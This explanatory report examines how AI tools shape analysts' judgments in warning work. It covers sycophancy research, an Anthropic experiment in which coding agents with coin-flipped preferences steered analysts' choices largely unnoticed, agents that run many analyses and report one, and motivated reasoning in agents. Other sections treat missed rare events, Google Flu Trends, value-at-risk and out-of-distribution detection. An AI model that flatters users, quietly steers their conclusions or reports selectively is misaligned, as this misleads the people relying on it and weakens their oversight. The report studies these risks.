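The experiment did not involve a personal ranking or a prior theory, and a bad song is much easier to recognise than an unimportant intelligence report. Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment with analysts, which is surprising because a centre could easily run one by giving two groups different ranking rules.

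In newer systems, an analyst's preferences can determine which analyses are done, not just the order of a list. In *Treadstone* (2026), a platform where people and AI agents analyse data together, an analyst can like an agent's post, and the likes steer what the agents do next without any explicit instruction. *Treadstone* acknowledges that making agreement this easy can encourage analysts to accept conclusions quickly instead of reasoning them through. The platform shows the evidence behind each claim, which partly counteracts this, but it has no step that forces analysts to think critically before they endorse a conclusion.

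### Models that adapt to the user's stated view

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user. Unlike the problem of one-sided questions, it can occur even when the question is neutral. Judith might write, "I think it's the smugglers again, but what do you make of this week's reports?" A sycophantic model bases its answer partly on her stated suspicion.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found this behaviour in all five AI assistants they tested in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. If a user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, a model's accuracy could fall by up to 27%. Training is a likely cause, because developers tune models partly on human ratings, and the study found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Those assistants are now several generations old and developers have worked on the problem since,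 so the 27% figure is a poor guide to a model that an agency would buy today. However, training still rewards agreement as long as people rate it highly.

A more recent experiment, in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), adapted a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason to measure how sycophancy affects people who are trying to find something out. Wason gave people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to discover the rule behind them by proposing other sets of three. Many guess that the numbers go up by two and propose only sets that fit, such as 8, 10, 12. The actual rule is any three increasing numbers, so all these proposals get a yes, and people grow more confident in the wrong rule.

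In the adapted version, 557 people worked with AI agents that gave them different kinds of feedback. An unmodified model made people less likely to discover the rule and inflated their confidence about as much as a model instructed to be sycophantic. People who received examples drawn without regard to their guess found the rule five times as often. The models didn't need to make false statements to have this effect, because examples that all fit a hypothesis can be true and still useless for testing it. A model that supplies Judith with genuine reports on smuggling would have the same effect.

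An analyst can still learn something from an agreeable model if she knows how agreeable it is. Suppose it agrees with her in 95% of cases when she is right and in 80% when she is wrong. Its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which should raise her confidence in her view from 50% to 54%. Its disagreement has a ratio of 0.05/0.20, or one quarter, which should lower her confidence from 50% to 20%. An objection from a sycophantic model is therefore much stronger evidence than its support, but an analyst with a favourite theory will probably give more weight to the support.

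### Anthropic's experiment with 50 analysts

In all these cases the analyst has a view and the system's output strengthens it. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) describes an Anthropic experiment that found strong influence in the opposite direction, with analysts mostly going with an AI agent's randomly assigned preference. Fifty people with experience in causal inference (working out from data what causes what) used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse a programme that advised the member farms of a fictional cooperative. Each had to say whether the cooperative should extend the programme to everyone or discontinue it.

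The analysis involved four choices that had no single right answer, followed by the recommendation. For each of these five decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the participant's agent would favour, and the participants did not know this. According to the Romanian news outlet Mediafax, the agents had to argue for their option without misrepresenting the data, and to change position if the evidence contradicted it.

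Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options, and Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report, gives the rate of agreement for each choice:

| Choice | The two options | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm equally, or by production | 90% |
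| Comparison | Changes over time, or levels after adjustment | 82% |
| Farms covered | All members, or only enrolled farms | 81% |

On average, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. Coin flips decided which option that was, so the figure would have been about 50% if the agent had no influence. An option was 72 percentage points more likely to win when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. An effect that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with 50 people.

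Some participants had already stated a preference before the agent argued for its own. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent favoured the other option and in 6% when it agreed with them. Because the agent's position was random, the difference between these rates measures its influence on these participants.

When participants disagreed with the agent, they kept their own choice in only 40% of cases and switched to the agent's in the rest. Confirmation bias should instead lead an analyst to look for faults in the agent's argument and keep her own choice.

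The experiment had no group with a neutral agent, so it cannot show whether agreement from the agent also made people's views firmer. The 6% looks very low, but nobody knows how often these analysts would have reconsidered without that agreement. Confirmation bias may well have affected the people whose agent happened to agree with them.

It is also debatable whether the 60% shows automation bias. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian commentary, objects that following a convincing, methodologically sound argument does not mean giving up one's independence. This is a fair point about an individual analyst, who can reasonably change her mind if she only slightly prefers yield per hectare and hears a good case for yield per unit of cost. But another agent would have made an equally honest case for yield per hectare. Across the whole group, the coin toss decided most of the choices,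 although the employer was paying for expertise.

The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the programme, 54% of analysts recommended an extension, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing. In the main statistical model, the effect was 17 points with a p-value of 0.069, above the usual threshold of 0.05. TecnoAndroid notes that the test was one-tailed, so it looked for an effect in only one direction, which makes a low p-value easier to get. The evidence for a direct effect on the recommendation is therefore fairly weak.

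By that stage the analysts had a numerical estimate, which they could compare with the task's threshold of 3% to 4% for a worthwhile gain in productivity. However, the estimate depended on the four earlier choices, which the agent had greatly influenced. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from the coin flips alone, whereas always guessing the more common answer would have been right 61% of the time. An analyst who resists the agent's conclusion may therefore still reach it by using the method the agent chose. For Judith, the equivalent would be an agent that never mentions smugglers but suggests counting only incidents that involve fuel.

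### Whose argument it was

After the task, participants recalled most of their decisions accurately. Yet 77% used the agent's arguments in at least one of their explanations, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any. Of those who answered the final questionnaire, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced these people about as much as it had influenced those who gave it the leading role.

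Repeating an argument without naming its source isn't necessarily dishonest or even a mistake. People often adopt arguments they find convincing, and few analysts would credit a textbook for every point they learned from it. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Leaving out the source also raises the double-counting problem again, because if Judith's supervisor reads the agent's argument on the dashboard and again in Judith's report, he has good reason to think that two sources agree.

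The problem grows with the number of analysts. In the experiment, separate coin flips set the preferences of each participant's agent, so the preferences varied. In a real agency, everyone's agent is likely to have the same preferences. Suppose five analysts would each otherwise be equally likely to choose either of two options, and each follows a shared agent 86% of the time. They will be unanimous in 47% of cases, compared with 6% if they decided independently. A manager who takes their unanimity as a sign that the question is settled would be mistaken.

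The participants might have behaved differently if they had suspected something. Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that six correctly guessed the study was about AI's influence on human decisions, but none guessed the coin flips. Wright also points out that the participants knew about causal inference but not about farming. Someone who had sat on a cooperative's board might have had firmer views on whether to weight farms by production. This limits the comparison with Judith, who has years of experience with her coast.

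Several other limits make the 86% a poor estimate for everyday work. The study covered one task, one profession and one model, Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers strengthened the agents' preferences to measure their effect, and an ordinary agent may argue for its option less firmly or not at all. Both options were always reasonable, so the experiment can't show how often analysts would follow an agent that was clearly wrong.

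The agent may even have helped analysts avoid clear mistakes. Three of the 50 analysts who used it made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 who chose to work without one. Those 11 also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes rather than 65. If the two groups had been equally prone to errors, a difference in error rates this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. But analysts chose whether to use the agent, and those who declined had less experience on average, so the difference could be due to the agent, to experience, or to both.

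This kind of influence can still contribute to confirmation bias later, because an output can give the analyst a view that she then defends. TecnoAndroid describes a study by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. When they saw deliberately wrong AI suggestions, they said "I don't know" far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. If an analyst who had no opinion becomes confident in a wrong output and words her next search to fit it, an error that began as automation bias continues as confirmation bias. Neither experiment ran long enough to show whether this happens.

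### One analysis chosen from many

Four choices with two options each give 16 possible analyses of the same farms, and in Anthropic's experiment all 16 would have been defensible. A person might run two or three of them, but an AI agent can run all 16 in minutes and then present one.

A standard calculation shows how misleading this can be. Suppose an analysis gives a statistically significant result 80% of the time if a real effect exists and 5% of the time if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 16, so one significant result takes a reader from 50% to 94%. Now suppose the agent ran 16 independent analyses and reported only one that came out significant. If there is no effect, the chance of getting at least one such result is

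$$1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 0.56$$

and if there is an effect it is nearly 1. The ratio drops to about 1.8, which should take the reader only to 64%. Analyses of the same data overlap a lot, so the right figure lies somewhere between 64% and 94%. The reader can't work it out from a report that describes a single analysis.

An agent can also be selective without rerunning an analysis, if its expectations influence which analysis it chooses. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) tested this by giving agents identical numbers with different descriptions of what the numbers represented. The researchers first measured each agent's beliefs about the topic under each description. They then let the agents analyse the data and draw their own conclusions, and examined the record of their reasoning and use of software tools.

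The description changed how some of the agents worked. Some behaved like a Bayesian analyst, who combines the data with prior beliefs, and in particular settings like a motivated reasoner, who handles evidence in a way that favours a preferred conclusion. This would be like Judith's agent analysing a table of night-time boat movements one way when the heading was "fishing" and another way when it was "suspected smuggling".

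An agent that applies Bayes' rule correctly can still mislead the person who reads its result. Suppose it starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of smuggling, and the boat data are uninformative, with a likelihood ratio of 1. It then reports a probability of 80%. Judith, who was at 50%, takes this for a finding from the data and moves to 80% herself. She wanted to know what the data added, but the agent gave her its prior belief. If she had told the agent about her smuggling theory beforehand, that prior might even have come from her.

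Reviewers usually receive the final report, and sometimes the code. They can check that the code runs, that the arithmetic is right and that the text matches the tables. Even if all of this is correct, the report may omit the analyses the agent ran and dropped, the ones it never considered, its initial beliefs and the wording of the request. Reviewers could find the dropped runs in a complete log, and could tell from the original prompt whether Judith had asked a leading question. The agent's initial beliefs are harder to recover because organisations rarely ask for or record them.

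Human analysts are selective too, and their notes are often worse than an agent's log. A person who tried six methods over two weeks may sincerely remember only two. But people's choices vary more than those of many copies of one agent. In a separate post about a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, Anthropic warned that AI's distinctive analytical choices could influence the collective understanding of the economy and society. The survey asked researchers about their use of AI and did not measure this effect.

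Turner expects himself to be able to explain why each choice fits the question and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives. For the farm data, that would mean reporting how many of the 16 analyses favour the programme. If 15 do, it hardly matters which one the agent preferred, but if 8 do, the choice of analysis has decided the result.

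## Rare events that the model does not represent

An unmodelled event is one for which the system has no category, no adequate training examples or no data feed. A dashboard can look completely normal during such an event. Similarly, if the cooperative's yields rose because many member farms had dug new wells, and nobody had recorded the wells, all 16 analyses might wrongly attribute the increase to the programme.

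### Rare events and unmodelled events

A model can represent an event even if it is rare. Suppose somebody hijacks a ferry on Judith's coast about once a decade. Her software has a category for hijackings, a few hundred foreign cases to learn from, and a steady supply of port police notes that would show the signs. It may detect a hijacking plot quite well, and her agency can check this by running old cases through it.

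If the software's only categories are bombing, hijacking, smuggling and technical faults, it cannot represent a plan to close a port by jamming ships' satellite navigation. It still receives the reports of ships drifting off course, but files them under technical faults.

Sometimes the model has a category for a rare event but very few examples of it. The software might have learned its label for attacks by divers from three incidents that happened decades ago in another sea. It would probably recognise a repeat of those incidents, but not a stranger buying diving equipment in an ordinary sports shop.

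The reports may also never arrive. If the police in one southern port stopped sending notes because nobody renewed the data link, the port would stay green on the map, which uses the same colour whether 200 reports produced no alerts or no reports came in.

Missing categories, examples and data feeds need different repairs. Adding a category takes an afternoon once somebody knows it is missing. Collecting good examples may take years, and adding a data feed requires an agreement with whoever has the data. An event can also surprise people for reasons unrelated to these gaps. Before the attacks on Israel in 1973 and 2023, for example, signs of preparation had reached the intelligence services.

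### Percentages that leave out unknown causes

Satellite images show forty lorries and several landing craft gathering near a northern port. The software knows three possible causes: a routine exercise, a relief delivery and smuggling. It estimates how likely this pattern would be under each, treats the three as equally common beforehand, and divides by the total so that the percentages add up to 100:

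$$P(\text{exercise} \mid \text{known cause}) = \frac{0.0092}{0.0092 + 0.0005 + 0.0003} = 0.92$$

Judith's screen shows "routine exercise, 92%". The division that produces this percentage cancels any factor common to all three likelihoods. If they were all a thousand times smaller because the lorries looked like nothing in the training data, the screen would still show 92%.

To get a proper probability, Judith also needs the chance that the cause is one of the three. Suppose her centre looks back at fifty similar gatherings and finds that 35 had a cause on the list. Then

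$$P(\text{exercise}) = 0.92 \times 0.70 \approx 0.64$$

Relief and smuggling together account for about 6%, and the remaining 30% belongs to causes missing from the software's list. These include film crews and regiments moving barracks, so the 30% is not the chance of an attack. But if one unlisted cause in ten is hostile, the chance of an unlisted hostile cause is 3%, which easily justifies ordering another image. The 70% is also rough, because it comes from only fifty cases, some of which may be mislabeled because an investigator also picked the nearest familiar explanation.

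This problem begins in training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs. Training does not require it to learn how either differs from an aeroplane, so it may confidently classify an aeroplane as a cat.

Low confidence does not reliably indicate a new cause either. Li and colleagues found that image classifiers were unusually uncertain about pictures containing several familiar objects, because more than one label was right. If Judith's software gives equal probability to an exercise and a relief delivery, both labels may be right because the army is practising relief deliveries.

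### What a quiet screen proves

Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody is preparing an attack on a given port this week, and that the software raises a false alarm in 5% of harmless weeks. The week passes without an alert. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an attack plan is now

$$P(\text{plan} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

where $p$ is the prior probability of 1%, $f$ the false-alarm rate of 5% and $d$ the share of such plans that the software detects.

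| Share of such plans detected | Probability of a plan after a quiet week |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11% |
| 5% | 1.00% |
| None | 1.05% |

If the software detects such plans reliably, a week without alerts is strong evidence of safety. If it detects only 5% of them and also raises false alarms in 5% of harmless weeks, Judith learns nothing from a quiet week. If it detects none, a quiet week very slightly raises the probability of a plan, because the software's only alerts are false alarms in harmless weeks. That increase is too small to matter in practice, but a green map would still be a poor reason to relax.

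Judith usually faces a mixture of familiar and unmodelled plots. Suppose familiar kinds account for 0.8 percentage points of the 1% risk, and the software detects 90% of them. Unmodelled plots account for the other 0.2 points, and it detects 5% of those. After a quiet week the total risk is about 0.29%, so she is right to feel reassured. But unmodelled plots now make up 70% of the remaining risk, up from 20%. If she has a free hour at the end of that week, she should therefore spend it on whatever the software covers worst.

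If the software doesn't report a type of event because it has no category for it, it will fail to report it next week for the same reason. Thirty weeks without a report are then hardly better evidence that no such event is occurring than one week is.

### The low-prevalence effect

People are also bad at finding rare things, so they may not notice what the software misses. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had 12 people look for tools in cluttered artificial pictures, a little like X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. At the lower rate, they were also much quicker to decide that a picture had no tool. Each person searched 2,000 pictures at that rate, so the 30% is based on about 20 tools per person.

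This rise in the share of missed targets when targets are rare is called the low-prevalence effect. Researchers have since found it in searches for driving hazards and skin lesions, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible, and that the effect has proved hard to reduce.

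Some of the misses may happen because someone who has pressed "no" 300 times in a row presses it again just as they notice the target. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that many misses disappeared when people could correct their last answer. But in later experiments with realistic X-rays of luggage, letting people correct their answers did not eliminate the effect. An undo button on Judith's alert list would probably let her recover a few missed alerts but leave most of the problem.

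*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the largest synthesis of this research, is a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It measured separately how well people can tell targets from other things (their sensitivity) and how much evidence they require before reporting a target (their criterion). Rarity raised the criterion by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but had no clear effect on sensitivity.

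The 1.8 figure is probably too high, although the direction of the shift is hardly in doubt. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which often means that small studies with weak results went unpublished. The researchers also could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

Demanding more evidence for rare things is often sensible. A person who wants to minimise the total cost of errors should report a target when the evidence has a likelihood ratio above

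$$\frac{1-b}{b} \times \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

where $b$ is the base rate and the $C$s are the costs of the two errors. If both errors cost the same, the threshold is 1 at a base rate of 50% and 99 at a base rate of 1%. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold at 1% falls back to 1. The shift becomes a mistake when people respond to the rarity and forget the costs, as they may do in warning work.

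The best evidence from a real workplace comes from breast screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), a hospital slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into its ordinary work over nine months. Cancer was still rare, at about 1% of cases instead of the usual 0.3%, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 images in one session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work, so those seven were not too faint to see.

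The radiologists also knew that the second reading was an experiment, which could have made them more willing to call an image suspicious. Evans and colleagues consider motivation an unlikely explanation because people should try harder when the patients seem real. But effort is only part of the objection, since in an experiment nobody has to call a healthy woman back for more tests. However, false positives were only slightly higher in the experiment, at 27% against 20%, and that difference could be chance.

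Attack plans are much rarer than the targets in most of these experiments. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used data from millions of searches in a game where players looked for illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Detection depended on how often each item appeared, so Judith might stay alert to threats in general, having met plenty of smugglers, and still overlook divers.

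Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift toward missing targets when people were told after every trial whether they were right, probably because the feedback kept reminding them how rare targets were. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead began to count milder cases as targets. An analyst rarely learns whether her judgments were right, so laboratory figures may overstate how much she will miss. After a long quiet spell, she might instead start to report trivial incidents as threats.

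Boredom may matter more than the criterion. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's thoughts drifted while they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most of the low-prevalence misses to drifting attention. If they are right, shorter shifts might help Judith more than reminders about the consequences of a miss. But the events Judith looks for are much rarer than 10%, and far more studies support the criterion result.

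Nearly everyone in these experiments knew what the target looked like. An analyst may not know what an unmodelled event looks like, so she would probably do worse than the experiments suggest.

### Noticing a single failure

Users learn to expect failures from an aid that fails often. Skitka's simulated aid was wrong on 12 of 100 events, so her students had some chance to learn from experience. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, tested the harder case in which the automation fails only once.

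One group of participants handled tracking, fuel management and engine monitoring at the same time in a flight simulator. A second group only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple watching task. The first group was worse at noticing a single automation failure than at noticing engine malfunctions when monitoring manually.

In both the busy group and the simple watching group, more people detected the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of the half-hour session than in the last ten. The group that did only the engine monitoring detected it equally well early and late. This may be because the task held people's attention and nothing competed with it, though this is a guess.

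Judith's day resembles the busy group's during the morning calls and the watching group's on a quiet afternoon. Detection fell within half an hour in both conditions. Her failure might come after eight months, and a green map would not show it.

### Google Flu Trends in 2009

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate from web searches the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Its engineers looked through 50 million common search queries for those whose weekly volume had risen and fallen with the official figures from ILINet, a network of clinics that report to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The model used about 40 of these queries. Its estimates appeared one to two weeks before ILINet's, which was the main reason to use it.

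The model covered flu, but its five years of training data contained only seasonal flu. It had no examples of the new strain of H1N1 influenza, often called swine flu, that emerged in Mexico in spring 2009 and spread to the United States.

*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) compared the model's estimates with ILINet's figures. The researchers worked at Google and the CDC, so they had little reason to exaggerate the failure. The correlation was 0.91 before the pandemic and fell to 0.29 in the first wave, from late March to early August. It recovered to 0.92 in the second wave, although the estimates were still much too low. This is possible because correlation measures whether two lines rise and fall together, so an estimate that is always half the true figure has a correlation of 1. Over the whole pandemic period, the model underestimated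 flu-like illness by an average of 1.4 percentage points, an error more than five times that of the previous six seasons.

The likely cause was the mix of queries. Searches about complications such as bronchitis and "pnumonia" (a common misspelling) made up 48% of the model's query volume, and searches about antibiotics and related illnesses such as strep throat made up another 28%. Only 8% concerned flu symptoms. During the pandemic, people searched less for complications. The first wave also came in spring and summer, when people with flu may use different words, and the model was based partly on Americans' winter search habits.

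The flu model could not have used "swine flu", the most obvious query. People were searching for it in large numbers, but the phrase had not tracked flu in earlier years, so a method that selects queries by past correlation would exclude it. Including it would have caused other problems, because healthy people also search for whatever is in the news.

Other evidence of the outbreak was available. Laboratories had identified the new virus in April, and ILINet, though slower, recorded the first wave. ILINet's figures may have been somewhat high, since people with mild symptoms seem to have gone to the doctor more readily in the first weeks.

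Google's own data also contained a warning. Before the pandemic, the queries "symptoms of flu" and "symptoms of bronchitis" had both followed ILINet closely. In 2009 the flu query still did, but the bronchitis query fell well below ILINet. Someone looking at the separate queries could have seen this divergence, which the single national estimate did not show, and suspected that the old relationship had broken down.

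Google updated the model in September 2009, and Cook and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between the new version and ILINet in the first wave. But Google built the new version with data from that wave, so the correlation shows that the model could fit the outbreak afterwards, not that it would have detected it at the time. Because of the enormous media attention, the comparison also leaves out two weeks around the start of May, when health officials would have particularly wanted a good estimate.

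The updated Google Flu Trends model was also wrong about the next unexpected flu season. In 2012–13, it overestimated flu by a wide margin and placed the peak three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*.

### Value-at-risk before the 2008 crisis

Banks had a similar problem with value-at-risk (VaR), which reduces thousands of positions to one measure of likely loss. A one-day 99% VaR of $50 million means the bank expects to lose more than $50 million on one trading day in 100. JPMorgan popularised the measure in the 1990s, and from 1996 international rules allowed large banks to use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses.

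A bank's one-day 99% value at risk (VaR) is the loss it should exceed on only 1% of days. It doesn't measure how large the losses on those days might be. Two banks can both have a VaR of $50 million when one would typically lose $60 million on such a day and the other $5 billion. VaR can even miss a danger completely. If a bank's only position is an insurance contract with a 0.5% chance of costing it $5 billion tomorrow, its 99% VaR is zero because the loss is less likely than 1%, even though its expected loss for the day is $25 million.

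The estimates also depended on recent prices. If a crash has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening on any trading day, a record of 500 days, or two years, has a 61% chance of containing no crash. American house prices had risen nationally for years before they peaked in 2006, so recent records contained no example of what followed. The Swiss bank UBS lost more than $18 billion on American mortgages in 2007. It told shareholders the next year that its risk staff had relied on AAA ratings without examining the underlying loans, much as an analyst might rely on a score on Judith's dashboard without drilling down.

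In August 2007 David Viniar, then Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, told the *Financial Times* that the bank was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If daily returns followed a bell curve, a loss of even seven standard deviations would occur about once in three billion years. The sensible conclusion is that returns do not follow that curve. Even an analyst who had been 99.9% sure of the bell curve should abandon it after one such day if a rival model gives that day a 1 in 10,000 chance. Calling the losses incredibly unlucky repeats the error behind the 92% figure, because it assumes that the right model is already on the list.

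There was evidence outside VaR. Defaults on new subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) were rising in 2006. As Joe Nocera reported in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2009, Goldman's managers noticed in December 2006 that the bank's mortgage business had lost money ten days in a row. They met, reviewed the positions and reduced the bank's exposure.

None of those losses was alarming on its own. If a desk loses money on half of all days, ten losing days in a row will occur by chance in about one year in nine, and more often across a bank with many desks. The run was therefore only a reason to check the positions, but checking them took little effort.

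A manager who checks value at risk (VaR) every morning for years, and sees losses stay within it on 99 days out of 100, will easily come to treat it as the whole risk. VaR's defenders say that it describes ordinary days well and that nobody should have taken it for a limit on losses. That is a fair defense of the measure, but it does little to keep managers from making this mistake.

### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

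Out-of-distribution detection could in principle warn analysts when an input is unlike the data a model was trained on. A report about drifting ships, for example, might be labeled "unfamiliar" instead of "technical fault". But most deployed systems still treat every input as belonging to a known class, according to *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of detection methods for diseased apple leaves.

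Researchers usually set a detector of unfamiliar inputs to accept 95% of familiar ones, then count how many unfamiliar ones it wrongly accepts. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested 21 detectors on several image classifiers, and the best combination still accepted 64.4% of the images from new classes. One strong classifier wrongly accepted an average of 21.2% on older tests but 65.0% on this one, so results on easier tests are a poor guide to results on harder ones.

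A detector with a 64% miss rate might still be useful. Suppose that 20 of Judith's 10,000 daily reports concern a plot that the model does not represent, and that a detector on her system performs as well as the best one on that test. It would flag 7 of those 20 reports, along with about 500 familiar ones by mistake. Reading everything it flagged would take her whole shift, but she would find seven reports on the plot, compared with about one if she read 500 reports at random. This assumes that results on photographs carry over to cables and police notes, which is uncertain.

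Choosing a detector is also difficult. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared five scoring methods and found that the best one changed in 7 of 13 deployment settings. An agency can't easily tell which method suits its own material, because it would need examples of surprising events it hasn't yet encountered.

Some failures are ones no human would make. On the industrial images in *ICONIC-444* (2026), the best detector on average, applied to a model trained to sort almonds, accepted 93.4% of rye flakes as familiar. That error is perhaps understandable, but the detector also accepted 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts.

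Li and colleagues argue that better scoring rules won't solve the problem of detecting new inputs, because detectors built on a classifier can only measure whether its answer is uncertain or its internal features are unusual, and neither is the same as whether the input is new. Across 14 image models, methods based on uncertainty accepted over 60% of new inputs on average. Very large models did better, but even the largest, trained on internet-scale data, still had an error of over 5% on a hard test because its features did not distinguish some new images from familiar ones.

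One remedy is to add a class for "anything else". In one experiment, a model learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of other things. It then correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" class but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. An agency that trains an "other threats" category on the surprises of the last decade may likewise be good at detecting events that resemble those surprises and poor at detecting the rest.

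Training a model to be less confident about strange inputs can also make it less accurate. In one experiment, it reduced accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar images. Judith's software could similarly learn to flag navigation jamming as unfamiliar but become worse at reading ordinary smuggling reports in an unusual dialect.

Bad tests account for part of this poor record. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, investigated a detector that scored 0.33 on a set of documents, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The supposedly new class had been in the training data. Removing it and retraining the model raised the score to 0.91. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, removing mislabelled images from 11 older test sets cut the average share of wrongly accepted images from 22.6% to 12.2%.

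Detectors can fail even in a clean test. When Balachandran held back newsgroup posts about Mac hardware as the new class, every detector trained only on familiar data scored between 0.51 and 0.60. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples of the new class scored 0.88. The data contained most of the information needed to identify the new class, but using it required knowing in advance what to look for, which nobody knows for an event the model does not represent.

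### Grouping reports without fixed categories

Clustering groups similar reports without a predefined list of categories, and a language model can then name each group. Four notes about drifting ships might appear under the name "vessels losing their position".

Small groups tend to disappear, however. K-means, a standard method, divides reports into a fixed number of groups in the way that minimises the total squared distance from the reports to their groups' centres. Suppose the four notes lie 3 units from the centre of the nearest large group. Merging them into it adds about $4 \times 3^2 = 36$ to the total. Splitting 500 smuggling reports into two equal groups, with centres half a unit either side of the old one, reduces the total by $500 \times 0.5^2 = 125$. If only one more group is allowed, K-means will therefore split the smuggling reports and leave the four notes in the large group.

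Language models don't remove this problem by themselves. According to *Universal Guideline-Driven Image Clustering via a Hybrid LLM Agent* (2026), most clustering methods that use them assume a known number of groups or groups of fairly similar size. The paper's method forms many small groups and then uses a language model to decide which ones belong together, so it can handle thousands of tiny groups. But Judith couldn't read a list of thousands, so she would need another ranking to choose among them.

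Most tools rank groups by size or by how central they are, so specialised material ends up near the bottom. *Discovery-Oriented Faceting* (2026) ranks them by how much they differ from the rest of the collection, which would move a group on prosthetic devices towards the top in a set of chemistry patents. This ranking is much closer to what a warning centre needs. But the tool first uses K-means to make 15 groups, which would average 667 reports each in a collection of 10,000. The ranking could help only if that step kept the reports about the drifting ships together in a distinct group.

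Whether a model gives a subject its own topic depends on more than the subject's size. In *Mapping Scientific Literature with Large Language Models and Topic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o-mini sorted scientific papers into topics and created one for microfluidics, the handling of tiny amounts of liquid, which accounted for only 1.6% of the abstracts. It created none for machine learning, although that was a prominent keyword among the papers' authors. A manager who saw the microfluidics topic might reasonably have concluded that the method found small subjects well, and would not have guessed that it had missed a big one.

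The centre would have to run clustering on all 10,000 reports, because the harbour pilot's note about unlit boats isn't among the 800 that passed Judith's filter. Even then, it would miss the port whose police stopped reporting in June, because missing reports can't be clustered or flagged as unfamiliar. Someone who remembers that the port used to send twenty notes a day is most likely to notice the gap.

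## Changing the display and the order of the analyst's work

Judith needs some expectation of her own before the map colours a port green if she is to notice that the port has gone silent. An agency can encourage its analysts to form such expectations by changing what they see first and what they must do before accepting an output. Most of these changes take extra time, and some make people reject correct outputs along with wrong ones.

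### Sources before the summary

The simplest change is to show an analyst some source material before the summary. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this order on 278 American adults, who judged four Amazon products as possible purchases for a friend. Each person read a product description, then an AI summary and four customer reviews in one order or the other, and rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. The researchers had edited the summaries by hand to make positive and negative versions, so a summary often contradicted the reviews.

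In the main statistical model, a summary moved people's attitude to the product by about 0.89 points when it came before the reviews and by 0.39 points when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries and often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them.

These were shoppers with four short reviews to read. Judith has fifty reports, so a workable version might show her five, drawn at random, before the summary appears. If two of the fifty concern a real plot, there is only a 19% chance that she would see at least one of them. The main benefit would be that her first impression didn't come from the model.

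### A recorded first judgment

In a judgment-first procedure, the analyst writes down her own estimate before the software shows its output. Langer, König and Busch (2020) tested different kinds of automated support for hiring decisions with 122 participants. Those who reviewed the candidates before they saw an automated ranking were more satisfied with their decisions and felt more capable than those who saw the ranking first.

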